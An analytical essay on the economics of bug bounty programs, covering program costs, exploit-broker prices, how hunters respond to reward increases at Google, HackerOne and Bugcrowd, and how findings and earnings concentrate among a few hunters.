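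The comparison is biased toward bounties because it leaves out the cost of the staff who check reports and values engineers only by the flaws they find, although they also fix flaws and design software that has fewer of them. Without rewards, Google's own team might also have found some of the 28% of Chrome flaws that were found through them, perhaps a month later.

Walshe and Simpson repeated the exercise for HackerOne, dividing the total that each of 212 programs had spent by the number of days since its launch. The average was $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $46,000 to $122,000. Most programs cost $250 a day or less, but a few cost far more, including PayPal's at $3,766 a day and the internet company Oath's at almost $1 million a year. The delivery company Postmates spent $26,124 on 75 flaws in its first week, or about $350 each.

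The paper's main conclusion is that an average program costs less than hiring two software engineers. By its own figures, the program also costs more than hiring one engineer, which it estimates at $65,133. That estimate covers an average London salary of $51,708 and recruitment, but not overheads. Adding overheads at 50% of salary, the rate Finifter and colleagues used, raises the engineer's first-year cost to about $91,000, which makes the average program cheaper.

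The $84,000 is also incomplete because it covers only rewards. HackerOne's basic 5% charge would bring it to about $88,000. Staff time would probably add much more, especially where many reports are bad. In the Pentagon pilot, other expenses were about as large as the rewards. At that ratio, the average HackerOne program would cost $168,000 a year, or nearly $1,080 per valid report. Walshe and Simpson also concede that the comparison is of limited use without a measure of engineers' productivity. They recommend bounties as a complement to other ways of finding flaws. Their evidence supports that recommendation better than it supports any claim about which is cheaper.

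### What exploit brokers offer

Zerodium, an exploit broker founded in 2015, was the first to publish a full price list. It offered $5,000 to $1.5 million per exploit (a working attack built on one or more flaws). By September 2019 it was offering $2.5 million for an attack on Android. Zerodium took down its website in January 2025, so its prices are no longer current, but they remain well above most vendor rewards. Google's best Android offer in 2026 is $1 million below Zerodium's 2019 price. Apple's $2 million offer is also lower, although bonuses can raise a reward above Zerodium's price.

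This gap does not by itself show that vendors pay too little, because most of what hunters report to vendors is of no use to a broker, whose customers want to break into particular phones, browsers and messaging apps without being noticed. A flaw that exposes one customer's invoices to another may be worth $2,000 to the vendor and nothing to a spy agency. Zerodium reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month in its later years. At its top price, that would buy about 5 to 14 exploits a year, whereas Google paid 747 hunters in 2025.

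Brokers also require more finished work than vendors do. Chrome's program pays for a report that proves a flaw exists, and according to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, the hunter can send a working exploit later and may earn a higher reward. A broker's buyer needs an attack that works reliably on current devices, which may take several flaws and months of work. Part of the broker's price covers that work, so the fair comparison is with a vendor's reward for a full exploit chain.

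The seller may also get less than the advertised price. Brokers may pay in stages and stop if the vendor fixes the flaw. Suppose a broker offers $1 million in four quarterly installments, starting at once, and there is a 20% chance each quarter that a fix ends the payments. The seller would then receive about $738,000 on average, and would have to keep the flaw secret in the meantime.

Google concedes in the FAQ that brokers may pay more, but argues that people who sell to them must stay silent and risk having the flaw used against activists or dissidents. Hunters who report to Google get public credit and can write about their work, so Google doesn't have to match the brokers' price for those who value these things. But the price gap matters a great deal for the few people who can build a complete attack on a modern phone and are willing to sell to either side. A vendor can't judge from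 a price list whether its reward is too low, because it would need to know how many of these people a higher offer would win over and how much harm that would prevent.

### The hours nobody paid for

Payment records leave out the work of hunters who earned nothing. Meta paid $5,000 per rewarded report in 2025, but only about $310 per report submitted. If the average report took ten hours, which is an illustrative guess, hunters as a group earned about $31 an hour. If they also spent 20 hours per report on searches that never led to one, they earned about $10 an hour.

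Without knowing how many hours hunters actually worked, nobody can say whether a finding that costs a vendor $1,000 took $500 or $20,000 worth of labor. Some of that labor may be a hobby or training that hunters would do anyway. Finifter and colleagues found that rewards did not typically add up to a full-time salary, and that most recipients had received only one. A low cost per finding may therefore mean that bounties are an efficient way to search, or that many hunters overestimate their chances and work for less than they would knowingly accept.

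## What happens to submissions when rewards change

Comparing programs that pay more with programs that pay less can't isolate the effect of higher rewards, because the vendors also differ in size, fame and how hard their software is to break. A sudden change in one program's rewards is better evidence. The best-studied case is Google's main program, which sharply raised its rewards on July 11, 2024, after leaving them almost unchanged since 2013.

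### Google's 2024 increase

Google's top basic reward roughly tripled, to $101,010. The reward for unrestricted access to a database behind its most sensitive services rose more than fivefold, from $13,337 to $75,000. Rewards for the least important sites barely changed. Google's engineers explained that flaws were taking much longer to find as the company's systems became more secure, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*.

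Wang and colleagues used the increase to estimate how hunters respond to money. Their data include 957 distinct flaws from the main program and its cloud offshoot, covering the 18 months before the change and the six months after it. (July 2024 counts as "after", although the old rewards still applied for its first ten days.) For comparison, they used two other Google programs, one for open-source software and one for ways of abusing Google's products, whose reward tables had stayed much the same since 2022. In those two programs, 199 hunters reported 367 flaws.

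This is an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a dated event. The simplest version compares averages. The main program received an average of 35.38 flaws a month before the increase and 48.33 after it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But comparing averages doesn't separate the effect of the increase from a trend that was already under way. If the count had been growing by one flaw a month throughout the two years, the later average would be 12 higher than the earlier one even if Google had not changed its rewards.

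A regression discontinuity allows for such a trend. Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July on, then measured the gap between the lines at July. They estimated a jump of 10.08 flaws a month, but the p-value was 0.27, meaning that chance alone would produce a jump at least that big about a quarter of the time. A hunter who starts looking in July may find nothing until October, so the count might rise gradually instead. They therefore tested whether the second line was steeper than the first, but the difference in slope wasn't statistically significant either.

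The last method, the Chow test, compares two separate lines fitted to the monthly counts with one line through all 24 months. The two lines fit better (p = 0.004), so the level or the trend probably changed around July 2024. The test can't identify the cause, and six monthly counts are very few for fitting a line.

### What the extra flaws cost

The number of flaws rose by 36.6%, while the mean reward rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. The elasticity of supply is therefore

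36.6% ÷ 177% = 0.21

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.45, so even an optimistic reading leaves the response well short of proportional.

Google's monthly bill, calculated as the number of flaws times the mean reward, rose from about $53,300 to $201,800. The additional $148,500 bought 12.95 more flaws a month, at about $11,500 each. That is almost three times the new mean reward, because Google also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway. The higher mean reward on those 35.38 flaws a month accounts for $94,400 of the increase, or nearly two-thirds.

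Any vendor that has to pay everyone the same rate faces this problem. If the reward is P and the elasticity is e, a small increase in the reward brings in extra flaws at a cost of

P × (1 + 1/e)

for each one. With an elasticity of 0.2, an extra flaw costs six times the going reward.

Google avoided some of this cost by aiming the increase at its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0. There the response looks very different:

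| | Flaws per month, before and after | Mean reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main program, all flaws | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Main program, top-tier flaws | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Comparison programs, all flaws | 14.88 → 16.50 | $1,783 → $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The number of top-tier flaws reported rose by 900%, while their mean reward rose by 124%. By the same calculation, each additional top-tier flaw cost about $17,600. Google had received so few of them before rewards rose that it spent little extra on flaws it would have received anyway.

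The elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain because it is based on about six top-tier flaws in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six. If hunters had happened to report 12 in the first period, the elasticity would have been about 3.2. The formula also gives large values when a quantity grows tenfold from a tiny base. Using logarithms, which treat a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall as changes of equal size, the top-tier elasticity is about 2.9 and the overall one is 0.31. A top-tier elasticity above 1 is fairly believable, but 7 isn't a sound basis for a budget.

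Wang and colleagues also used two other definitions of a valuable flaw. For flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was 0.24, about the same as for all flaws. For "high-merit" reports, which reviewers had marked as exceptionally good, it was 1.34 (2.16 in an earlier version of the paper). A flaw's tier depends on the target, not on the severity of the attack, so hunters seem to have moved to better-paid targets without finding a much larger proportion of severe flaws. The top-tier result therefore matters less to a vendor that cares mainly about severity.

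### Which hunters responded

Higher rewards could work by getting existing hunters to do more or by attracting new ones. Wang and colleagues define veterans as hunters who had reported to the program before the July 2024 change. Veterans found fewer flaws in total after the change, but some hunters leave in any period, and the drop was no larger than usual.

However, veterans found more top-tier flaws and submitted more high-merit reports than before. Apparently they could already do this work, and the new rewards made it worth their time.

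Newcomers found a larger share of all flaws than newcomers had in either the previous six months or the same months of 2023. Yet the number of people sending a first report each month didn't clearly rise, and the number who found a real flaw within six months grew only modestly. Most newcomers never found one. The increase in share came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers, and no one person accounted for it.

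Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of hunter. "Incidental" hunters come across a flaw while using a Google product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up. Paying them more changes little, because they weren't searching for flaws. "Professional" hunters treat the work as a major source of income and choose targets accordingly. This explanation fits the data, but Wang and colleagues had no information on anyone's job, hours or earnings elsewhere. The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, worked harder, or moved from another company's program.

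If hunters moved to Google from another vendor, that vendor lost them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no major competing program changed its rewards much in the same period, so Google became more attractive relative to its rivals. If every vendor had tripled its rewards, hunters would have had no new reason to switch to Google, and Google's gain would probably have been smaller. The elasticity for one program therefore probably overstates the effect of raising rewards across the industry.

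### How well the Google result holds up

The overall increase depends on flaws in Google Cloud, the company's cloud computing business. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, leaving 500 flaws from 266 hunters, the increase disappeared. Google launched the separate cloud program in October 2024, three months after it raised rewards. According to Google (2025), the launch moved more than 150 products into the top two reward tiers. The publicity and the new tiers may have brought in Cloud flaws that the July reward increase alone would not have.

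Excluding Cloud may also hide a real effect. Cloud had supplied about 40% of the main program's flaws before the split, so the remaining sample is much smaller. In December 2024, Google offered a large grant to a few top hunters in the main program, which also drew them away from ordinary bounty work. The increases in top-tier flaws and high-merit reports remain when Cloud is excluded, so they are better supported than the increase in the total.

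Another weakness is that the mean reward can rise even when the posted rewards stay the same. It rose by 76% in the comparison programs, so the new table probably doesn't explain all of the 177% rise in the main program. Subtracting the comparison programs' growth in flaws and mean reward from the main program's leaves 25.8% more flaws for 101% more pay, an elasticity of 0.26. That is still low, so this weakness doesn't overturn the finding that the total number of flaws responds weakly to rewards.

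The top-tier and high-merit results have a different problem, because Google changed more than the reward amounts. The best-paid column covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account in the old table, but covers Tier 0 sites and any flaw with "global impact" in the new one. If reviewers applied the top-tier label more freely after July, part of the tenfold increase comes from relabeling.

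Google also introduced its multipliers for report quality on the same day. High-merit reports may have become more common because Google now paid 50% more for careful writing, or because reviewers had a new reason to mark reports as good. In either case, the increase would not show whether a higher basic reward improves quality.

Finally, the main results cover only six months. In Wang and colleagues' later data, the program's total was still growing in 2025, but top-tier flaws and high-merit reports tapered off later that year. Hunters may have cleared a backlog of flaws that had not been worth looking for at the old rewards. If so, the lasting effect is smaller than the initial one. The comparison programs can't be used to test this, because Google added AI products to the abuse program in 2025 and the number of flaws reported there rose too.

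### The estimate from HackerOne

Google is an unusual vendor, with famous products and large rewards. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020 to study ordinary companies. The dataset has more than 3,800 observations, each covering one program in one month, and over 50,000 valid reports. Unlike the data in earlier research, it includes private programs. The median reward was $367.

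They found an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program. The number comes from a regression, which estimates how the count of valid reports varies with the reward when other measured factors stay the same. They used the natural logarithm of the reward, and the coefficient on it was between 0.68 and 0.79 in their main models. To turn such a coefficient into an elasticity, one divides it by the number of reports. The median program received four valid reports a month:

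0.79 ÷ 4 = 0.20, and 0.68 ÷ 4 = 0.17

In practical terms, a company that doubled its reward would receive about half a report more each month (0.79 × 0.69 = 0.55).

The model assumes that doubling the reward adds the same half report whether a program gets four reports a month or 40, so the elasticity shrinks as programs get bigger. At eight reports a month it is 0.1. The sample's total implies a mean of about 13 reports a month, where the elasticity would be 0.06. The range of 0.1 to 0.2 therefore applies to fairly small programs, not to HackerOne as a whole.

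The result also depends on the form of the equation. When Sridhar and Ng used the reward in dollars instead of its logarithm, their coefficients implied an elasticity of about 0.09 at the median reward. When they also controlled for lasting differences between programs, the implied elasticity fell to about 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A more basic problem is that companies set their rewards partly in response to the reports they get. A vendor that receives few reports may raise its reward to attract more, which would make high rewards look ineffective. Economists often address this with an "instrument", something that affects reports only by changing the reward. Sridhar and Ng used instruments for two other factors: news of data breaches for the number of new programs on the platform, and earlier repair times for current ones. They had no instrument for the reward,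 so the elasticity is the least protected of their main results against this problem.

Sridhar and Ng also had no reliable measure of severity. Severe flaws are harder to find and earn more, so a month with one critical flaw can show a high average reward and few reports. This makes hunters look less responsive to rewards than they are, and Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they probably underestimate the elasticity. The missing data on scope could have the opposite effect if companies tend to raise rewards when they open more of their systems to hunters.

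HackerOne funded the study, employed Ng and had formerly employed Sridhar, but the authors state that they were free to report any result that didn't identify a company or hunter. They conclude that companies with little money can still benefit from bounties, which could help HackerOne win customers. Their finding that hunters care little about price supports that conclusion, but a weak response to price at the median doesn't show that a low reward will attract the hunters a small company needs.

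The company's size and fame hardly mattered either. A company at the 75th percentile of revenue received only 0.05 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th, or one more every 20 months. For Twitter followers, used as a proxy for fame, the difference was 0.09 reports a month. However, Sridhar and Ng had only one revenue figure and one follower count for each company, which they applied to the whole period.

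Differences between sectors were larger. Compared with programs in sectors the study didn't estimate separately, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month and retailers about 1.4 fewer, which are substantial gaps when the median is four. Medical companies received 4.6 fewer, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much. Some people who find flaws in banks may not report them because criminals can easily make money from stolen bank details. Banks may also have better security. The data can't separate these explanations, and in the model without instruments, the estimate for finance shrinks to 1.1 fewer reports and is no longer statistically significant.

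*Hacking for Good* (Sridhar 2019), an undergraduate thesis and earlier version of the study, gave the same elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. But it concluded that new programs take reports away from existing ones and found no decline in reports as programs age, whereas the 2021 paper found no clear effect of new programs and did find a decline with age. This suggests that the elasticity estimate deserves more trust than the other two findings, though it could still be biased.

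### When the crowd grew and pay fell

The pandemic offers a test of what happens when the number of hunters changes for reasons unrelated to rewards. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, obtained Bugcrowd's internal data and compared March to May 2020, when many countries were in lockdown, with the same months of other years:

| | March–May 2019 | March–May 2020 | Change |
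|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 | +151% |
| Valid reports, including duplicates | 9,525 | 25,864 | +172% |
| Paid reports (distinct flaws) | 3,444 | 4,232 | +23% |
| Chance that a valid report earned a reward | 36% | 16% | −55% |

The number of active hunters rose by 72%. The new hunters weren't sending rubbish, since the valid rate, counting duplicates as valid, rose slightly from 45% to 49%. But most of what they found was already known. Distinct flaws grew by 23%, hardly more than the 21% growth of the year before. As a result, the average reward per valid report fell by 66%, to $122. (Some of these programs pay only in reputation points. Without them, the fall was 45%.)

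Extra hunters barely increased the number of distinct flaws found where the targets stayed the same. Valid reports to public programs more than tripled, from 5,417 to 17,429, but distinct flaws rose only from 1,109 to 1,145. Private programs accounted for nearly all the growth in distinct flaws, with about 750 more than in 2019, and the number of active private programs had almost doubled.

Zrahia and colleagues argue that hunters would have found more than twice as many distinct flaws if there had been enough new programs to keep a valid report's chance of payment at its usual level. This assumes that people who had been finding well-known flaws in public programs would have found new ones elsewhere at the normal rate. New programs have easy flaws that nobody has reported yet, so an increase is plausible, but its size is a guess.

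The researchers attribute the surge in reports during lockdowns to people who had lost their jobs or been placed on leave. This fits with what happened later: hunters who joined during those months sent 89% fewer reports a year later, a much steeper fall than for earlier newcomers. But India and Turkey account for about 93% of the additional reports, and Turkey's total rose from 472 to 7,724. Lockdowns affected much of the world, so something more local, such as training courses or shared tools, may have contributed.

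This study doesn't estimate an elasticity, because the crowd grew first and pay fell as a result. Pay per valid report fell by 66% while valid reports rose by 172%, so a simple comparison would give an elasticity of −2.6 and wrongly suggest that paying hunters less makes them work more. Sridhar and Ng's estimate could have a milder version of this problem, since busy programs and busy months may differ from quiet ones in ways that also change the average reward.

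### Why the total barely moves while rare findings might

The estimates from Google and HackerOne are close, at 0.21 and 0.1 to 0.2, but this is partly luck because each depends heavily on the method used. Both imply that the total number of flaws reported grows far less than in proportion to the reward.

Sridhar and Ng infer from this that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, an elasticity of 0.2 would mean that reputation is worth four times as much to hunters as the money. For the average flaw at Google before the increase, the reputation would be worth about $6,000, which seems high for a routine finding.

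The pandemic data suggest another explanation. Hunters can work much more and still find few new flaws, because they keep finding the same ones. Higher rewards might therefore attract a lot of extra work that a count of distinct flaws doesn't show. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on whether hours or duplicate reports rose after a reward increase, but Wang and colleagues counted only distinct flaws.

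Submissions of rare, difficult flaws may respond more to rewards, because fewer people compete to find them and the search takes long enough for money to matter. Google's top-tier results suggest this, as do HackerOne's program managers, who told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price and the best hunters care most. A platform-wide average could easily hide this pattern. If the elasticity were 7 for 1% of flaws and 0.15 for the other 99%, the average would be only 0.22.

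This gives vendors a reason to raise rewards for a few important targets rather than across the board. At an elasticity of 0.2, a general increase mostly pays for flaws that hunters would have reported anyway, while a targeted one costs little if nobody responds. However, the evidence for a strong response comes from about 26 top-tier flaws at one very large company. None of these studies shows what happens when a vendor stops paying altogether, as the open-source project curl later did.

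## How findings and earnings are spread among hunters

In most bounty programs, a small minority of hunters makes a large share of the findings. The share depends on which hunters a study includes and whether it counts valid reports, paid reports or money. Hunters' shares of reports and money can differ because some programs don't pay. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu published a study of HackerOne and the Chinese platform Wooyun in 2015, and Grossklags later presented it to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the FTC's *PrivacyCon Segment 4 Transcript* (2016), a third of the HackerOne programs in their data paid nothing, yet those programs received 20% of all contributions.

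### The share of the top few

On Wooyun, hunters could report flaws in almost any organization's website, whether or not the organization had agreed. If the organization didn't fix a flaw within 45 days, the report became public, as Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* explains. Hunters' main reward was prestige. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, by Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, covers 3,254 hunters and 16,446 reports over three and a half years. According to Peters (2015), in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, 191 of these hunters averaged 43 reports each, and the other 3,063 averaged about three. About 6% of the hunters therefore produced roughly half of the reports.

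Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the public lists of credited hunters from 82 programs that paid money. They matched more than 6,400 names by hand to 2,504 people. About 60% of them had earned only one bounty, and the top fifth had earned 64% of all bounties. The true concentration was probably higher, because some programs list only names and the researchers counted each listing as one contribution. They therefore counted a hunter with 30 findings under a single entry the same as a hunter with one.

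One-time hunters are much rarer on Open Bug Bounty, the platform that *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examines. About 19% of hunters there had disclosed only one flaw, a third of the share that Hata and colleagues found, though the paper calls its figure fairly typical of bug bounties. Luna, Allodi and Cremonini (2019), in *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs*, compared HackerOne with a closed program for selected Google employees. They warn that programs differ so much in their hunters and software that a generic comparison can lead to wrong conclusions.

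The most widely quoted figure is that the top 7% of hunters make nearly 40% of valid submissions. It appears in the paper by Sridhar and Ng, who had HackerOne's internal records, so a reader could easily take it for HackerOne's own count. In fact they cite *Fixing a Hole: The Labor Market for Bugs*, a 2017 book chapter by Ellis, Huang, Siegel, Moussouris and Houghton. Facebook funded that research, which covers 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's own program over 45 months. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* gives the underlying numbers. The 7% of hunters with ten or more findings received 1,622 bounties, and everyone else received 2,523:

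1,622 ÷ (1,622 + 2,523) = 39%

The figure therefore leaves out valid reports that weren't paid, and it combines data from a platform, HackerOne, with data from a single vendor, Facebook. The cutoff of ten findings was also easier to reach at Facebook, where the data cover almost twice as much time. Ellis and colleagues could not match Facebook's hunters to HackerOne's usernames, so someone with six paid reports from each would count as two people below the cutoff.

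In the same data, the top 1% of hunters were six people on HackerOne, with 161 paid reports between them, and seven at Facebook, with 274. Together those 13 people made 10% of the total.

| Data | Top group | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wooyun (Peters) | 6% of hunters | about 50% of reports |
| HackerOne and Facebook (Trail of Bits) | 1% of paid hunters | 10% of paid reports |
| HackerOne and Facebook (Trail of Bits) | 7% of paid hunters | 39% of paid reports |
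| 82 programs (Hata and colleagues) | 20% of credited hunters | 64% of bounties |

### One program, worked by hand

curl, an open-source project that makes a tool for transferring data over the internet, published a list of its best-paid hunters in 2024. By October of that year it had paid 27 people for 69 reports since the program began in April 2019:

| Hunter | Paid reports | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
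| Harry Sintonen | 25 | $29,620 |
| Hiroki Kurosawa | 8 | $9,800 |
| Axel Chong | 4 | $7,680 |
| Patrick Monnerat | 4 | $7,300 |
| z2_ | 3 | $4,080 |
| 22 others | 25 | $25,780 |
| Total | 69 | $84,260 |

Sintonen made 36% of the paid reports (25 ÷ 69). The top five hunters made 64% of them (44 ÷ 69) and earned 69% of the money ($58,480 ÷ $84,260). None of the other 22 had more than two paid reports, so 19 must have had one and three had two.

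Sintonen's lead came from the number of reports. The average reward for Sintonen's 25 reports was $1,185, slightly below the program's overall average of $1,221, though the comparison is rough because curl paid only a few hundred dollars per flaw in its early years. Even the dominant hunter earned only about $5,400 a year from the program.

One hunter can change shares like these a lot. Without Sintonen, the leading hunter's share would be 18% (8 of 44 reports) instead of 36%, and the top five's would be 48% instead of 64%. It would therefore be unwise to generalize from the 36% to other small programs. The top five are 19% of curl's paid hunters, and their 64% share equals that of the top fifth in Hata and colleagues' data, but with so few people this is probably a coincidence.

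### What the top hunters earn

Even the top hunters in a bug bounty program have not always earned much from it. According to Trail of Bits, the top seven hunters at Facebook averaged $34,255 a year from the program, slightly less than a pest control worker earns in Mississippi. The top six on HackerOne averaged $16,544.

Both figures probably understate what these people made while they were hunting. The averages spread each hunter's findings over the whole period, so someone who hunted for only one year at Facebook would have that year's income divided by almost four. One Facebook hunter earned $183,000 in 21 months, or about $104,000 a year. The averages also leave out income from other programs.

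Top earnings have grown since then. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019), more than 50 hunters earned over $100,000 in a year, and six had passed $1 million in lifetime earnings. Paganini (2023), in *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters*, reports that by October 2023 thirty hunters had passed $1 million and one of them had passed $4 million. Those thirty together earned at least $33 million, or 11% of everything HackerOne's programs had paid by then.

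Many other hunters earn very little. Bugcrowd (2018) counted 566 hunters who were paid a total of $724,014 between January 2013 and June 2015. That averages about $1,280 each over two and a half years, and with a skewed distribution the typical hunter would have received less.

Percentages of "hunters" can be badly misleading when the group isn't clearly defined. HackerOne reported in *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018) that over 3% of its hunters earned more than $100,000 a year. Trail of Bits mentions 300,000 sign-ups. If 3% of those people, or 9,000, had earned that much, HackerOne's programs would have paid them at least $900 million a year, but total payments since the platform's founding reached $100 million only in May 2020. The percentage must refer to a much smaller group. Sridhar and Ng mention a HackerOne survey of 1,698 top hunters, and 3% of those would be 51 people, which is close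 to the count published in 2019.

Counting every registered account, by contrast, makes inequality look extreme. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) gives over one million registered hunters and $40 million in earnings for 2020, an average of at most $40 per account. In *Fixing a Hole*, the top 1% of paid hunters on HackerOne was six people, so there were about 600 paid hunters in all. If all 300,000 accounts counted as hunters, 0.2% of hunters would have received all the bounties. But many of the other accounts belong to people who signed up and never looked for a flaw. Counting only paid hunters is also biased, because it leaves out those who searched hard and found nothing.

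### How much could be luck

Some concentration would appear even if all hunters were equally good. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) models discovery as a chain in which each finding leads to another with a fixed probability, β. This model can be used to estimate how much concentration luck alone would produce. If every credited hunter starts with one finding and has the same β, the share who stop at one is 1 − β. To match the 60% of hunters whom Hata and colleagues found with a single bounty, β has to be 0.4.

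Out of 100 such hunters, 60 would have one finding, 24 would have two and 16 would have three or more, for a total of 167 findings. The top 20 hunters would be the 16 with three or more, who would have 59 findings, and four of those with two, who would have eight. Together, these 20 would have 67 of the 167 findings, or 40%.

The top fifth's actual share was 64%, so luck among otherwise equal hunters could produce much of the concentration, but not all of it. The baseline depends little on the 60% figure. If only half of the hunters stopped at one finding, the top fifth would still have only about 43% of the findings.

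Talent need not explain the gap. Some hunters put in more hours than others. According to HackerOne figures cited by Sridhar and Ng, the vast majority work part time and 27% are full-time students. A hunter who joined three years ago has also had more time to build up findings than one who joined last month.

Luck can also turn into a lasting advantage. An early find raises a hunter's reputation, which brings invitations to private programs, where the next find is easier because fewer hunters compete. This process, called preferential attachment, tends to produce a power law, a distribution with a very long tail of extreme values. On Open Bug Bounty, a log-normal distribution fitted the number of flaws per hunter slightly better than a power law did. A log-normal can arise when advantages such as skill, time and better tools multiply. But the two curves look alike over most of their range,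 so the slightly better fit is weak evidence against preferential attachment.

### Invitations, specialization and skill

Private invitations can't be the main cause of concentration everywhere, because findings were highly concentrated on Wooyun, where hunters needed no invitation to test a website, and in curl's program, which was open to anyone. Invitations may still add to the concentration on other platforms. About 79% of HackerOne's programs were private when Sridhar and Ng wrote, and most studies use public data that largely leave them out. A hunter's existing relationships can also raise pay. HackerOne advises hunters to build good relationships with particular programs, since most programs raise their rewards as reports improve. A fair test of invitations would compare hunters just above and just below the reputation needed to get one, because their skill should be nearly the same.

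Knowing one product well is a more plausible explanation for curl. According to the project, its best hunters understand the network protocols, curl's architecture and its source code, and look for inconsistencies between them. They also search earlier reports and fixes for remaining gaps. Much of this knowledge would be little help in attacking a bank's website.

Hata and colleagues found a similar group of specialists. Some active hunters worked almost only on the Chromium and Mozilla browsers, while a larger number moved among many other programs. The researchers surveyed three specialists and four of the others. The three specialists took a day to a week to find and report a flaw, and they chose programs because they used the product or liked the organization. The other four took six hours at most and cared more about the money. Seven people are too few to represent 2,504 hunters, but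 their answers fit the pattern in the larger data.

*Diversity or Concentration?*, by Huang, Siegel and colleagues, seems to show that hunters on HackerOne specialize. Among 567 hunters who had worked on more than one program, each hunter's three favorite programs accounted for 90% of submissions on average. Among the 214 who had earned money from at least two programs, the top three brought in 96% of the bounties. These figures are high partly because anyone with only two or three programs has a share of 100% by definition, and most hunters probably fall into that group.

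Huang and colleagues sorted hunters into ten groups by reputation. Hunters with low reputations spread their reports fairly widely across programs, those in the middle concentrated on a few, and those at the top spread their work more widely than average. Huang and colleagues recommend starting with a few programs and branching out later. That advice goes beyond the evidence, since they compared different hunters and didn't follow the same ones over time.

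The top 1% of hunters on HackerOne sold findings to nearly five programs each on average. This could reflect general skill, which should bring success against unrelated targets, but a person with 27 findings also has more chances to appear in five programs than a person with two. Following hunters when they move to a new program would give better evidence. Previous leaders should soon lead there too if skill matters most, but begin near the average if knowledge of one product matters most. Ellis and colleagues suggested that top hunters might have improved with practice, started with more talent, or be professionals competing with hobbyists. According to Trail of Bits, their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

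### Teams and automated hunters

All of these studies treat each account as one person, which is sometimes wrong. Trail of Bits suspects that some top performers are teams sharing an account. Five people who each found ten flaws would look like one hunter who found 50. HackerOne (2019) credits hunters working in teams with more than 250 valid flaws. Hata and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding names that looked like companies or laboratories, but this would have missed a team with an ordinary username.

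Automation also lets one person do the work of several. Two of the browser specialists told Hata and colleagues that they worked several hours a week while their computers ran all the time. Some of curl's best hunters write their own fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and run them on code that the project's own fuzzers have not covered well. Trail of Bits suggests that others set up scanners and wait for new programs to open. These tools give hunters an advantage, but someone had to know what to build and where to use it.

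Automated systems now hunt for bugs too. In June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. A system that can test many websites at once can build reputation quickly, even if a good human hunter could have found every flaw it reports. A high rank therefore shows that a system has made many valid reports, but doesn't by itself show that it can find flaws people can't.

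Such tools could make findings more or less concentrated. A few well-funded companies will take a growing share if only they can run the tools, but if every hunter has them, differences in hours and technical knowledge may matter less. By October 2023, 61% of hunters were already experimenting with generative AI, according to Paganini. By spring 2026, AI-assisted reports were common enough that Google changed what it paid for. Automation may also have less effect on earnings than on the number of reports, since many hunters running similar tools will find the same flaws and only the first to report each one will be paid.

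### Whether concentration is a weakness

A vendor that relies on a few hunters can lose much of its supply when one of them leaves. Sintonen alone sent curl a paid report about every two and a half months. Others might eventually have found some of those flaws, but perhaps only after an attacker had. Sridhar and Ng worry that rich companies could outbid small ones for the best hunters. Google already pays some established hunters a retainer on top of rewards, which appealed to Jack Cable, a top HackerOne hunter. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, was less concerned, arguing that small companies can recruit hunters during the two or three years it takes to earn a strong reputation.

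New hunters have to build a record in public programs, where competition is heaviest, before they get invited to private ones. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens describe how insecure this work is for hunters.

Concentration could instead mean that bounties sort people well. A vendor doesn't know beforehand who will be good at breaking its product, so it lets everyone try and pays only those who succeed. The many hunters who find one flaw and leave are also useful. In *Fixing a Hole*, hunters with fewer than ten findings submitted 61% of the paid reports. On Wooyun, the less active majority found more of the unusual kinds of flaw, while most of the top group specialized in two common ones. The top group's reports were slightly more severe on average.

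Researchers draw opposite advice from these similar patterns. Ellis and colleagues recommend designing programs around the best hunters, with private invitations, rewards that rise with each valid report, and grants that hunters keep even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits goes further and suggests hiring such people as consultants, but it is itself a consultancy that sells code audits. The Wooyun researchers advise managers to attract as many hunters as possible, because more people bring a wider range of approaches, according to Route Fifty's *More white hats improve security, researchers demonstrate* (2015).

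Maillart and colleagues also favor large crowds. In 35 public HackerOne programs, the number of findings rose more than proportionally with the number of hunters. They also found that a single hunter can expect only a limited number of findings in any one program, and that the distribution of findings per hunter cuts off at around 40. Even the best few hunters run out of ideas, and others who think differently can find more. But a program with many easy flaws will attract many hunters, so the correlation doesn't show that larger crowds caused the additional findings.

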